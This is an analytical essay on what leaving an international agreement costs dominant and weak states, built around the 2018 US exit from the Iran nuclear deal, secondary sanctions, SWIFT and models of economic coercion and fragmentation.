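# Asymmetric exit costs: what leaving an international agreement costs dominant powers and weak states

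## What leaving an agreement costs, and what an economic chokepoint is

Most international agreements let members leave. A member that leaves usually loses the benefits the agreement brought, and the other members may find ways to penalise it. In May 2018 the United States left the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the 2015 agreement under which Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from economic sanctions. Much of the immediate loss fell on Iran and on European companies that had resumed business there, because the United States threatened to punish foreign firms that stayed. Scholars and officials disagree about whether a powerful state can repeatedly leave agreements while other countries bear most of the losses. The question also matters for any future agreement on artificial intelligence, because a few states control the supply of advanced chips.

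### The bill for leaving

Exit here means a state's open, declared departure from an agreement, whereas a state that cheats remains a member and breaks the rules in secret. *Exiting Treaties* (2005), by the law professor Laurence Helfer, shows that the two have different legal consequences. A state that follows a treaty's withdrawal clause breaks no law, so the other members gain no right to suspend their own obligations in response, and the treaty's tribunals cannot hold the state responsible for leaving.

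Most withdrawal clauses require advance notice but no reason, and the typical notice is a letter of two or three paragraphs. Arms control treaties have stricter wording. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed withdrawal only if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised a party's "supreme interests", but the withdrawing party alone judged whether they had.

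Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. From 1975 onwards, there was about one withdrawal every ten days. The data cannot show whether some countries leave more often than others, so they cannot settle whether power makes exit easier. A routine withdrawal from a defunct labour convention also counts the same as the abandonment of an arms treaty.

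The biggest loss for a state that leaves an agreement is usually the benefits of membership, and how much it loses depends on whether the remaining members can shut it out of them. A country that quits a trade agreement may lose its lower tariffs as soon as the exit takes effect, but one that quits an agreement to cut air pollution still breathes the cleaner air that its neighbours pay for.

Other members may also retaliate. The treaty gives them no remedy against a lawful exit, so they have to use other measures, such as trade sanctions or cuts in military aid. Helfer expects this to be uncommon. Punishment also hurts the country imposing it, and each remaining member would rather another did it, so the likeliest punishers are powerful countries such as the United States. Even they hold back. American law authorised trade sanctions against whaling nations that ignored the International Whaling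 Commission's rules, including nations that had left the whaling convention, but as of 2005 the United States had never imposed them, partly because its other dealings with Russia and Japan mattered more. If powerful countries do most of the punishing, it is hard to see who would punish them for leaving, though Helfer does not draw out this implication.

A leaving state loses its rights inside the agreement as well. It can no longer send delegates to negotiations, bring disputes, or put its own nationals on the bodies that monitor compliance. (It also stops paying dues, which some governments have given as their reason for going.)

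Leaving an agreement can also affect the terms of later ones. Governments that have watched a state leave may refuse to deal with it, or may first demand extra assurances and concessions. Helfer conjectures that an occasional lawful exit does modest harm of this kind, while a string of exits does about as much as a record of broken treaties. His example was the United States in the early 2000s, which had rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and the International Criminal Court. Some scholars think reputations are specific to an issue, so other governments may distrust a state on climate but still trust it on trade. If they are right, this harm could be small.

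The whole bill makes a simple sum:

exit cost = benefits lost + retaliation + rights lost + worse terms later − what staying would have cost

The cost of staying has to be subtracted because a state that wants to leave normally finds membership a burden. Suppose leaving would cost a state 10 in lost benefits, 6 in retaliation, 2 in lost rights and 4 in worse terms later, while staying would cost it 15. The net cost of leaving is 7, so the state stays.

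Suppose the same state also controls an economic chokepoint, a point in an economic network that others must pass through and that one state can close to them. By threatening to close it, the state can deter foreign governments from retaliating. It can also use pressure to recover some of the benefits it got by consent under the agreement, because foreign firms have to comply with its measures whatever their own governments think. If retaliation falls from 6 to 1 and lost benefits from 10 to 5, the sum becomes −3, and the state gains by leaving. Foreign firms have lost business, and foreign governments have lost a remedy. Using a chokepoint to make others bear the losses from one's own exit is cost shifting. It is less obvious how a chokepoint could shift the lost rights or the worse terms later, and much of the disagreement about dominant states is about how large those two items are.

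### Unequal dependence

The idea that trade gives one partner power over another goes back at least to the economist Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), written with Nazi Germany's trade policy in mind. Both sides gain from trade, so either can hurt the other by stopping it, but the harm is rarely equal. In the late 1930s, Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, while Bulgaria accounted for only a percent or two of Germany's. Either government could have ended the trade, but only Bulgaria would have faced a national crisis, and both governments knew it. Hirschman argued that the stronger partner's power came from how hard it would be for the weaker partner to replace it.

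Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye refined the point in *Power and Interdependence* (1977) by separating sensitivity from vulnerability. Sensitivity is how much a change abroad costs a country before it alters its policies, and vulnerability is the cost that remains after it has done what it can to adjust. Two countries that import the same share of their oil are equally sensitive to a price rise, but if one can switch to domestic wells at moderate expense and the other has none, only the second is badly vulnerable. A country gains lasting power from its partner's vulnerability, because sensitivity alone fades as the partner adapts.

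A dominant state is one on whose market, currency or technology the other parties depend more than it depends on theirs. Such a state can gain from leaving an agreement even without a chokepoint. Helfer describes a case from the end of the Uruguay Round, the trade talks that created the World Trade Organization in the 1990s. The United States and the European Communities withdrew from the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which gave developing countries special benefits, and joined the new organisation, whose obligations came as a single package. Developing countries had to accept the package or do without treaty terms from the two largest markets, while the two powers that left bore very little of the cost of their exit.

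### Hubs, chokepoints and panopticons

In 2018, many of the American penalties applied to foreign firms, some of which had no presence in the United States. Market size and bilateral trade do not fully explain what happened that year. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) look instead at the shape of the networks that carry money and information.

These networks tend to grow lopsided. A bank joining a payments system wants to connect to the institutions that most other banks already use, so over time a few hubs come to handle most of the traffic, without anyone having planned it. SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to send one another payment instructions, began in 1973 as a cooperative of European and American banks that did not want to depend on a rival system from the bank now known as Citibank. In 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used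 it. By 2016 it had some 11,000 member institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year. A bank cannot easily switch to another service, because it would have to persuade its counterparts to switch at the same time.

Farrell and Newman identify two ways a state can exploit a hub. With the panopticon effect, the state reads the information that passes through the hub to learn what its adversaries are doing. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few watchers could observe everyone. With the chokepoint effect, the state bars adversaries from the hub, or penalises third parties for letting them use it. The first effect helps with the second, because a government that can see who is paying whom can identify whom to cut off.

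A state can exploit a hub only if it has physical or legal jurisdiction over it and domestic institutions that can use that jurisdiction. Farrell and Newman's two cases differ on these points. Much of the internet's traffic and many of its largest companies fall under American jurisdiction, so Washington can collect information. But it has no domestic institutions for ordering that another country be shut out, so it has the panopticon effect but not the chokepoint effect. For financial messaging the institutions exist, but SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels, and the United States and its allies can use both effects "so long as they agree". In 2018 they did not agree, so the American threat had to rely on what Washington controlled alone, above all access to American banks and the American market.

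Keohane and Nye granted that the United States looked like a hub, but they thought that there were several possible hubs and that the gaps between the others would fill in with time. Farrell and Newman answer that the main networks have become more centralised. They limit this claim to the short to medium term, exclude commodities with many suppliers and no shared infrastructure, and present their two cases as a test of plausibility. Their theory explains well why a chokepoint works when a state first closes it. It does not settle how long the chokepoint keeps working after repeated use, and the paper treats overuse as a real possibility.

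### Primary and secondary sanctions

The United States uses its position to apply pressure through two kinds of sanctions. Primary sanctions cover US persons and transactions that involve the United States, so an American manufacturer may not sell to the target country, and a New York bank may not process the payment. Secondary sanctions penalize foreign firms for dealings that have no US link. The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from the Iran Nuclear Deal* (2018), a legal briefing for members of Congress, describes secondary sanctions as based on US law but aimed at non-US parties for conduct outside US territory.

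If a Spanish company sells machine parts to a factory in Iran and takes payment in euros through a Spanish bank, primary sanctions do not cover the sale. Under secondary sanctions, Washington can threaten to cut off the company's access to American customers and the bank's accounts with American banks, which the bank needs for dollar payments. Neither has broken Spanish law, but each has to choose between Iran and the United States, and most firms of any size readily choose the United States. After the 2018 announcement, the French finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, complained that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet".

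This distinction shaped who stood to lose from an American exit. Under the Iran deal, Washington had mainly eased its secondary sanctions. Most of the ban on Americans' own trade with Iran stayed in force, with exceptions for commercial aircraft, carpets, food, and the foreign subsidiaries of US companies. Apart from aircraft makers, American businesses had gained little from the deal and had little to lose when it ended, while European businesses had gained a market.

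### The Iran deal and the American departure

Iran concluded the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) in Vienna on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also took part. Iran agreed that for 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, compared with the roughly 90 per cent needed for a weapon, and hold no more than 300 kilograms of it. It cut its installed centrifuges, which enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,100, stopped enrichment at its underground site at Fordow, and agreed to rebuild a reactor at Arak so that it could not make weapons-grade plutonium. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency were to monitor all of this, in some respects for 25 years. According to The Straits Times' *Main provisions of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal abandoned by Trump* (2026), the deal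 aimed to lengthen the time Iran would need to produce a bomb from two or three months to a year.

In exchange, the United Nations, the European Union and the United States lifted sanctions on Iran's oil, banking, shipping and other industries, and the EU let Iranian banks back into SWIFT. Iran stated on record that if sanctions returned, it would treat that as grounds to stop performing its side of the agreement "in whole or in part".

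The negotiators devised the procedure now known as snapback for the opposite case, in which Iran failed to perform. A participant with a complaint took it to a joint commission, and from there to foreign ministers or an advisory board, a process of about 35 days. If the participant was still dissatisfied, it could notify the UN Security Council, which then had 30 days to pass a resolution *continuing* the relief. Without that resolution, the old UN sanctions came back. A veto normally blocks sanctions, but here it would restore them, so Russia and China could not prevent their return. Iran could in principle use the same route, but it would only have brought back sanctions on itself. The agreement thus set a heavy penalty for Iranian non-performance, while the only consequence of an American departure was that Iran might resume its programme.

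The law did not prevent withdrawal either. The deal was an unsigned document made up of "voluntary measures", and both the Obama and the Trump administrations treated it as a political commitment, which a state can abandon at any time without breaking international law. Some European officials argued that the Security Council had made the deal binding by endorsing it in Resolution 2231. The Congressional Research Service found no clear answer. The resolution "calls upon" states to support the deal, and lawyers disagree about whether this wording creates a legal duty. In 1971 the International Court of Justice held that similar wording in a resolution about South Africa created one, though it relied on the history of that resolution.

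*Elements of Its Own Demise* (2019), a paper from George Mason University, argues that President Obama's decision not to submit the deal to the Senate as a treaty helped to bring about the American exit. The argument has some merit, since a treaty would have needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and so considerable Republican support. But ratification would probably have been a weaker legal barrier than the paper suggests. On the usual view, as Helfer notes, a president may withdraw the country from a ratified treaty without Congress if he follows the treaty's own rules, as George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

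On 8 May 2018, after a last appeal from European allies, Trump announced that the United States was leaving the Iran nuclear deal. In *Trump announces US withdrawing from Iran nuclear deal*, Conor Finnegan (2018) reported for ABC News that Trump promised sanctions at the "highest level" and threatened any nation that helped Iran towards nuclear weapons. The law firm Steptoe noted in *President Announces Withdrawal from JCPOA and Reimposition of Nuclear-Based Sanctions on Iran* that the administration bypassed the deal's dispute procedure. Trump ordered his officials to restore all the primary and secondary sanctions that the United States had lifted, and companies around the world had 90 or 180 days, depending on their line of business, to leave Iran.

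## The case that leaving is nearly free for a state that holds a chokepoint

After the United States left the Iran deal in May 2018, the remaining governments all wanted to keep it, but the European ones could not keep their own companies in Iran. In *Meeting the challenge of secondary sanctions*, a 2019 paper for the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, Ellie Geranmayeh and Manuel Lafont Rapnouil argued that the threat of American penalties alone drove European companies out and undercut the deal. The sanctions worked even though Washington had little international support and was acting against an agreement that the previous administration had concluded. Geranmayeh and Lafont Rapnouil thought this could well happen again.

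On this argument, a state that holds a chokepoint can leave an agreement and put its demands directly to companies in the countries that stayed. Each company compares its earnings in the country the demands target with its earnings in the leaving state's market, and most comply. The remaining governments still have an agreement, but it no longer brings much trade, and if they retaliate, they do so on behalf of companies that have already complied. The leaving state loses little and can do the same with the next agreement.

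Geranmayeh and Lafont Rapnouil make a weaker claim. They think Europe could make such exits expensive if it were willing to threaten American companies in return, but they report that, as of 2019, European governments had not significantly changed Washington's position.

American officials described the same mechanism as a free choice for foreign companies. *Billions at stake as U.S. tells foreign firms to stop doing business* (Smith, NBC News) reports that Richard Grenell, the US ambassador to Germany, tweeted on the night of the announcement that German companies in Iran "should wind down operations immediately". A few days later, a CNN interviewer asked John Bolton, the national security adviser, whether European firms might face sanctions, and he replied, "It's possible," according to DW. In August Trump tweeted that anyone doing business with Iran would "NOT be doing business with the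 United States".

The United States also put pressure on governments. CNN (2018) reported that Woody Johnson, its ambassador in London, had urged Britain to break with its European partners over Iran or risk "serious trade consequences" for British businesses. Exit costs include retaliation against the state that leaves, but here the leaving state was threatening retaliation against another.

### How the pressure spread

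The United States restored the sanctions in two rounds, according to *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the Re-Imposition of Sanctions* (2018), guidance from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control. After 6 August 2018, the penalties again covered Iran's purchases of dollar banknotes, its trade in gold, steel, aluminium and coal, its government debt and its car industry. The heavier measures returned after 4 November and covered oil, ports, shipping and insurance, as well as foreign banks' dealings with Iran's central bank.

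The wind-down periods were partly a concession. A European exporter that had delivered its goods before the deadline, under a contract signed before 8 May, could still collect payment afterwards, as long as the money did not pass through the American financial system. This made it cheaper for companies to obey, since they did not have to write off what Iranian customers owed them. Companies had months to finish existing work, but OFAC warned that in any later enforcement case it would check whether they had taken on new Iranian business during that time.

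Banks were among the first to move. Banque de Commerce et de Placements (BCP), a Geneva bank that financed Iranian oil cargoes, stopped all new Iran business after 8 May, citing the wind-down rules of OFAC, the US sanctions office, in a statement to Reuters carried by Swissinfo. BCP had told its customers, including the Greek refiner Hellenic Petroleum, that it would finance no Iranian oil after 30 June, according to sources cited in AOG Digital's *Europe's Iranian Oil Purchases Set to Plummet*. The German lender DZ Bank planned to stop its Iran transactions in July. Europe had stopped buying Iranian oil in 2012 because its own governments banned the trade. In 2018 those governments wanted the deal to continue, but the purchases were ending anyway because refiners could not get credit.

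The effect reached beyond American allies. According to bne IntelliNews' *Nuclear deal exit latest* (2018), two Indian banks asked exporters to finish their Iranian transactions by August, and the Russian oil company Lukoil also pulled back.

The largest international banks had little business in Iran to withdraw. Adebahr (2018) points out in *Europe and Iran* that they had stayed away throughout the life of the deal because American primary sanctions and rules against money laundering still worried them. The American exit therefore cannot explain all of the business that Europe failed to do in Iran after 2018.

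Insurers and shipping companies soon followed the banks. By mid-May the German insurer Allianz and the Danish operator Maersk Tankers were winding down their Iranian business (bne IntelliNews, *Total set to abandon Iran deal unless US waiver is granted*, 2018). Brian Hook, the American special representative for Iran, told reporters at a State Department (2018) briefing in November that crude tankers usually carry cover of $1 billion or more, and that Iranian insurers could not pay for a major spill. He warned ports and canal operators that they would probably have to pay instead. Asked whether the sanctions were making shipping more dangerous, Hook said it was up to Iran to make it safe. Even a port authority unconcerned about American sanctions law now had a reason to turn Iranian tankers away.

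By then, Hook said, more than a hundred corporations had announced that they were leaving Iran or cancelling investments there. He called this "pre-compliance".

### SWIFT disconnects the Iranian banks

Washington should have found SWIFT harder to use, because on Farrell and Newman's account it needed its allies' agreement. The allies did agree in 2012, when an EU regulation required SWIFT to cut off Iranian banks. SWIFT reconnected some of them in February 2016, according to Euromoney's *Banking*. In 2018 the EU tried to use its blocking law, which forbids European firms to obey certain foreign sanctions, to stop SWIFT from cutting off Iranian banks again.

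In a call with reporters on 2 November, US Treasury secretary Steven Mnuchin said that SWIFT had to disconnect, "as soon as technologically feasible", every Iranian bank the Treasury designated, or it could face sanctions itself (transcript in Iran Watch, *Briefing on Iran Sanctions*, 2018). Humanitarian payments could continue through banks the Treasury had not designated, he said.

On 5 November the Treasury sanctioned more than 700 people, companies, ships and aircraft, including Iran's central bank, in what The Iran Primer describes as its largest single-day action against Iran. SWIFT announced the same day that it was suspending certain Iranian banks. It called the step "regrettable" and said that it was protecting the stability of the global financial system. Radio Farda's *SWIFT Says Suspending Some Iranian Banks' Access* noted that the statement did not mention American sanctions.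 SWIFT may have left them out for legal reasons, because a European company that admitted to obeying them would have been admitting that it broke the blocking law.

It was hard to believe that Washington would shut SWIFT out of the dollar system. Geranmayeh and Lafont Rapnouil thought sanctions on the organisation would be "bizarre", because American banks depend on it too. But the United States also threatened individual members of SWIFT's board, who, according to Adebahr, included the bosses of Citi and J.P. Morgan. Those directors had to worry about American penalties whatever the EU decided. This goes slightly beyond Farrell and Newman's account, because Washington closed a chokepoint it was supposed to share with its allies, over their objections.

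The effect spread well beyond the banks on the list. Adebahr writes that after SWIFT gave way, even second- and third-tier European banks refused to make any Iran-related payments for their customers, including payments in euros.

### The firm's calculation

A company can decide to leave without expecting punishment. It leaves if

*p* × *V* > *π*

where *p* is the chance that the United States will punish it for staying, *V* is the value of its access to the American market and American banks, and *π* is its profit from Iran.

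A hypothetical manufacturer has €50 million a year at stake in Iran and €1 billion in the United States, so its break-even risk of punishment is 50 divided by 1,000, or 5 per cent. If the directors put the risk at 6 per cent, they leave Iran, even though they think they would very probably go unpunished if they stayed. Knudsen (2020), in *The weaponisation of the US financial system*, makes the same comparison for whole economies. The American economy was worth nearly €20 trillion and the Iranian one €390 billion, about fifty to one, and he calls the choice for European businesses "simple".

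US sanctions can cut a small firm off from Iran even if it has no American customers and its *V* is zero, because it needs a bank to receive its payments. Suppose such a firm earns €2 million a year from selling machine tools to Iran. Its bank earns perhaps €20,000 in fees on those payments and has €500 million a year that depends on access to dollars, so the bank's break-even risk is 0.004 per cent, or one in 25,000. The bank refuses the payments and the firm loses its Iranian customers. Geranmayeh and Lafont Rapnouil make this point about small and medium-sized companies in general, and it also helps explain why the banks left Iran early. They had less to gain there than the companies they served, and at least as much to lose in the United States.

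Companies have to guess *p*, and vague rules raise their guess. When European governments asked OFAC to clarify the sanctions, it responded slowly or inadequately, and most commentators, according to Geranmayeh and Lafont Rapnouil, think it was vague on purpose. OFAC also surprised many Europeans by listing Parsian Bank, a well-known private Iranian bank, over alleged links to the Revolutionary Guards, the military force that also controls a large part of the Iranian economy. European banks then had to cut their ties to Parsian. Knudsen cites a Swiss IT company that ran a lost-luggage system for two Iranian airlines. OFAC fined it $7.8 million because its servers were in Atlanta. Few companies could be certain that they had no similar link to the United States.

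The threat also does little harm to the United States, provided that companies believe it. Shutting a large European company out of the American market would have hurt that company's American lenders, investors and employees too. But European companies generally left before the United States had begun any proceedings against them, so it did not have to find out how much harm such a punishment would do at home.

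The inequality treats punishment as all or nothing, although a fine may cost much less than exclusion. It also covers only one year, although exclusion could last for many. A blocking law would add an expected fine to the cost of leaving, but most of the companies and lawyers Geranmayeh and Lafont Rapnouil interviewed did not expect European governments to enforce theirs.

### Total and the South Pars gas field

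In July 2017 the French oil company Total signed a contract, worth $5 billion over 20 years according to Smith, to develop part of Iran's offshore South Pars gas field with a Chinese partner. The gas was for Iran's domestic market, and Total maintained that the contract complied with American, European and French law at the time. On 16 May 2018, eight days after Trump's announcement, Total said in a press release, *US withdrawal from the JCPOA* (2018), that it would wind up the project before 4 November unless Washington gave it a waiver that included protection from secondary sanctions.

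Total said that it "cannot afford to be exposed to any secondary sanction". American banks took part in more than 90 per cent of its financing operations, American investors held more than 30 per cent of its shares, and it had over $10 billion of capital employed in the United States. It had spent less than €40 million on the South Pars contract and told investors that leaving would not affect its target of increasing production by 5 per cent a year.

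The $10 billion should be compared with the profit Total expected from the field, which it did not publish. The €40 million doesn't belong in the comparison because Total had already spent it and would not get it back by staying.

Suppose, for illustration, that the project would have brought Total $1 billion in profit over its life, and that exclusion from the United States would have cost it half of its American capital, or $5 billion. The break-even risk is then 20 per cent, and a bold board might have stayed. But Total also relied on American banks to finance projects worldwide. If losing those banks would have cost it another $15 billion, the break-even risk falls to 5 per cent. On these numbers, most of the pressure to leave came from Total's dependence on American banks rather than from its American oil and gas assets.

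Total had some reason to stress its American exposure, as it was asking Washington for a waiver and had to justify itself to Tehran. But its figures are specific, and a listed company would take a risk by misstating them. DW's *China's CNPC takes over Total's share in Iran gas project* (2018) cites an August report by the Iranian state news agency that Total's Chinese partner had taken over its share, which would give the Chinese company 80 per cent of the project. Total had lost a 20-year contract and Iran had lost its European partner in the field, in which no American company had a stake.

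### Food and medicine

Companies also stopped some business that the sanctions allowed. OFAC stated that foreign companies could generally keep selling food, medicine and medical devices to Iran, unless the sale involved someone on the American sanctions list, such as the Revolutionary Guards or certain Iranian banks. But Adebahr reports that by late 2018 European companies were having trouble getting paid for these goods. The EU had asked Washington to name one Iranian bank as a safe channel for humanitarian payments, and Washington had refused.

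This was over-compliance, the refusal of lawful business from fear of sanctions. A bank that handles a lawful sale of medicine runs a small risk of punishment, because the buyer may turn out to have an owner on the sanctions list. Adebahr puts the Revolutionary Guards' share of the Iranian economy at between a fifth and a third, and Mnuchin told banks to be "very careful" that humanitarian payments were not disguised transactions. A bank that earns a few hundred euros from a shipment of medicine has no reason to investigate who owns the hospital supplier when it is simpler to refuse.

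In an excerpt that Daily Alert carried, Helmut Gottlieb, who ran the Hamburg branch of Iran's Bank Melli, claimed that German banks were rejecting 80 to 85 per cent of all payments. He had an interest in making the problem look large, but the German side did not really dispute it. The Bundesbank said it could not force banks to accept payments, and one compliance chief defended the refusals by saying the Revolutionary Guards might ultimately be involved.

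Knudsen found the same reluctance over medical supplies in 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic. But some of the shortages had a different cause. The medical exemptions did not cover protective equipment such as masks, so a company that declined to sell masks to Iran may have been reading the rules correctly.

Over-compliance strengthens the argument that the United States loses little by leaving, because foreign companies do more than Washington has ordered, at their own expense. But the same caution kept the big banks out of Iran between 2016 and 2018, when the United States had formally lifted sanctions and was supposed to be delivering the benefits of doing so. A government that relies on companies' fear may not be able to remove that fear when it wants to reward another country.

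### What the United States had to lose

Most primary sanctions had stayed in place after the deal was signed, so American companies lost little business when the United States left. Carl Bildt, a former Swedish prime minister, complained that the sanctions were "hardly hitting any U.S. companies" and aimed mainly at European ones.

Passenger aircraft were the main exception. According to Smith, Boeing had agreed to sell 80 aircraft to IranAir at a list price of about $17 billion and another 30 to Aseman Airlines for $3 billion. Airbus had agreed to sell IranAir 100 aircraft for about $19 billion, and had delivered three. Airbus needed an American licence because at least a tenth of its components came from the United States, so Washington could cancel both companies' orders by withdrawing permission.

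Knudsen observes that Boeing lost just as much as Airbus, which is a fair objection to Bildt. Airlines rarely pay list prices, and Boeing had delivered nothing, so it lost future income of uncertain size. Boeing said publicly that it would follow the government's lead. Even so, the loss was real, and the claim that exit is free has to be weakened to a claim that it is cheap.

The exit could also have cost Americans indirectly, through the price of oil. If Iranian exports had stopped overnight, the world price would probably have risen and American drivers would have paid more. Washington therefore gave temporary exemptions to eight buyers of Iranian oil, among them China, India and Turkey. Hook told the State Department briefing that the administration did not want to raise the price of oil. A barrel cost $74 when Trump left the deal, reached $85 according to Adebahr, and was about $72 in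 November. The exemptions kept down the cost of the exit at home but let Iran go on selling some oil for a time, although it had to keep the money in foreign accounts and could spend it only on permitted goods.

Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, told the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, on 21 May that the sanctions would impose "economic challenges to America as well", because American businesses would love to sell to Iran. In the speech, published as *US Sec. State Pompeo* (2018), he said he thought these losses were worth accepting. He argued that staying in the deal did harm too, since Iran was spending the money from sanctions relief on armed groups across the Middle East. For anyone who accepts that argument, avoiding this harm outweighs the economic cost of leaving, and the United States comes out ahead.

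### What would count against this view

If the argument is right, the companies most exposed to the United States should leave Iran first, whatever their governments want. The early evidence mostly fits. In May 2018 AFP reported, in an article carried by SpaceWar, that small German savings banks were still preparing export documents for trade with Iran. The European-Iranian Trade Bank in Hamburg still offered its full services, though it warned customers that other European banks might restrict payments. If companies with large American interests had stayed in Iran for years and gone unpunished, the inequality would be wrong, or at least *p* would have to be far lower than companies feared.

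A historical exception came in the early 1980s, when the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. European executives said openly that they would disregard the American sanctions if their governments ordered them to, and Washington eventually gave way. Geranmayeh and Lafont Rapnouil point out that European and American finance became far more integrated afterwards. If this explains the difference, American power to shift the costs of exit depends on how closely other countries' banks are tied to American ones, and that can change again.

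The view also implies that the chokepoint still works after repeated use. Jack Lew, Obama's last Treasury secretary, doubted this in 2016, when he warned that "sanctions overreach" could in time drive business away from the American financial system. Lew would look right if large companies traded steadily through channels that avoid the dollar, or if a foreign government made Washington change its sanctions by penalising American companies.

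Two other costs would not show up in trade figures. One is worse terms for the United States in later agreements, and the other is Iran's response, which the inequality leaves out. If Iran enriched uranium beyond the deal's limits or interfered with the oil trade, the United States could face costs it could not pass on to European companies.

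## The case that the dominant state also pays

The United States appears to have lost little by its 2018 exit if we count only the months in which European companies left Iran. Critics of that conclusion make two separate arguments. The delayed-cost view holds that the dominant state loses later, because other governments trust its promises less and its allies try to depend on it less, which weakens its chokepoint as they succeed. The counter-leverage view holds that how much the dominant state loses by leaving depends on whether the other party can do it serious harm in return.

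The two views are compatible, but different evidence would support each. A delayed cost should build up over years, even when the abandoned partner was weak, while retaliation should come sooner and only from states able to carry it out.

The simplest delayed harm to a dominant state that leaves an agreement is that other governments discount its promises. Suppose sanctions relief would be worth 100 to a country if it lasted. If the country's government sees a 90 per cent chance that Washington will keep its word, the offer is worth 90 and can secure a concession that the country values at up to 90. If the chance falls to 50 per cent, Washington has to offer relief worth 180 if it lasted to secure the same concession. The size of the discount in practice depends on how governments treat a state that has left, and only later agreements can show that.

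### Why a dominant state can gain from restraint

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) gives the most careful version of the delayed-cost view. It calls a state that controls inputs other countries need a hegemon, and its main case is American control of financial services. The world gains from having one large payments system, but everyone then has poor alternatives if the state that controls it threatens to shut them out.

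Their model has three steps. Governments first set policy for their own banks, and can tax or subsidise the use of the hegemon's system and of a home-grown one. The hegemon then makes each foreign bank a take-it-or-leave-it offer: accept a costly demand or lose access. Finally, the banks decide and do their business. A bank accepts if

*V* − *T* ≥ *V*°

where *V* is its profit with access to the hegemon's system, *T* is the cost of the demand, and *V*° is its profit with only the home system. The hegemon's power is the gap between *V* and *V*°, and without any limit on its demands it takes the whole gap.

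Say a country's banks earn 100 with the dollar system and 40 without it (the numbers are illustrative). The hegemon can demand up to 60, which leaves the country no better off than it would be without the dollar system. The country's government can see this coming, and every payment its banks make in dollars keeps the home system small. It does better to bar its banks from the dollar system and subsidise the home one, which improves once all of them use it and lets them earn 50. Other governments reason the same way. Each exit makes the dollar system less useful to the rest, which Clayton and colleagues call a "fragmentation doom loop", and the hegemon eventually has nobody left to threaten.

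Now suppose the hegemon can bind itself to take no more than a fifth of the 100. The country keeps 80, which is better than 50, so its banks stay, and the hegemon collects 20 instead of nothing. Clayton and colleagues prove, for the simple version of their model, that the hegemon is better off with a low enough limit on its share than with no limit. They suggest that bodies such as the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization have worked partly in this way, as limits that kept other countries inside an American system.

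The model does not include treaties or exits, but the Iran deal resembles such a limit in that Washington had promised not to use its secondary sanctions against most foreign trade with Iran. It withdrew that promise in 2018.

The model does not explain how a hegemon commits itself to keeping its word. Once the country has let its home system run down, its banks would again earn only 40 without dollars, and a hegemon that broke its word could take 60 instead of 20. A hegemon that considers only the present should therefore leave. Clayton and colleagues also describe complete decoupling as an extreme result, and in their general model governments reduce their dependence on the hegemon without cutting every tie.

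### How small an alternative can be

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger argue in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), an article for the IMF's magazine, that governments can resist American pressure without giving up the dollar altogether, which few could do. A medium-sized economy can withstand much of the pressure a hegemon can apply if a rival provider has a tenth of the market. A disproportionate part of any loss of American power would come as a Chinese alternative grew from 1 per cent of the market to 10, and further Chinese gains would matter less.

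The reason is in the formula for how much the price of a country's imported services rises when the hegemon withdraws its share of them:

price multiple = (1 / (1 − *ω*))^(1/(*σ* − 1))

Here *ω* is the share of those imports that the hegemon controls, and *σ* measures how easily buyers can switch between foreign suppliers. For finance, Clayton and colleagues set *σ* at 1.78, which means switching is hard. When the hegemon withdraws, the price of imported financial services rises about 19-fold if it controls 90 per cent of them and about eightfold if it controls 80 per cent. For goods, where they set *σ* at 6, the same drop in share lowers the multiple only from about 1.6 to 1.4. The loss to the whole economy is far smaller than these price rises, because countries have their own banks and spend relatively little on finance. Estimates of *σ* for financial services are also noisy.

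Clayton and colleagues calculate shares of 80 or 90 per cent for a coalition of the United States, the euro area, Britain, Japan, Switzerland and other partners. If the United States angers these allies by leaving an agreement, it puts at risk power that it shares with them.

Farrell and Newman similarly warned in 2019 that the more a privileged state exploits its position in a network, the more other states will act in ways that weaken the network. They expected rivals such as Russia and China to wear it down slowly. Faster change would require American allies to defect, since West European states control important hubs or could credibly build their own. They thought a lasting quarrel over secondary sanctions could bring a "slow erosion" of American power, though they made no precise predictions.

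Russia is the best evidence that preparation helps. After its seizure of Crimea in 2014 brought Western sanctions, it expanded its domestic payments system and connected it to Chinese ones. Clayton and colleagues think this partly explains why the financial sanctions of 2022 had a somewhat muted effect. Russia also kept earning money from oil and gas, so it is hard to say how much the payments system contributed. No American exit prompted Russia to prepare. Using a chokepoint to coerce others weakens it whether or not the coercing state has left an agreement, so the delayed-cost view applies to exits only as far as the leaving state uses coercion to limit the consequences of leaving.

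### A two-period example

Suppose a state gains *G* now by leaving an agreement and using its chokepoint to shift the cost. In a later period, other states may have diversified, which would destroy an amount *K* of the chokepoint's value. If the exit raises the probability of that by *q*, and the state treats one unit of later value as worth *δ* units today, leaving pays when

*G* > *δ* × *q* × *K*

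As an illustration, let *G* be 3, the net gain in the earlier sum for the state with a chokepoint. That sum did not count any weakening of the chokepoint. If *K* is 40 and *δ* is 0.9, leaving is no longer worthwhile once *q* reaches 3 divided by 36, or about 8 per cent. An exit that raises the chance of diversification by 5 percentage points has an expected later loss of 1.8, so the state gains by leaving. At 10 points the expected loss is 3.6, and the state should stay.

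| Value that diversification would destroy (*K*) | Exit stops paying at *q* = (*δ* = 0.9) | Exit stops paying at *q* = (*δ* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 60% |
| 20 | 17% | 30% |
| 40 | 8% | 15% |
| 100 | 3% | 6% |

The right-hand column might describe a government that expects to leave office soon and gives little weight to its successors' problems. Such a government could leave an agreement even if doing so harms its own country over time.

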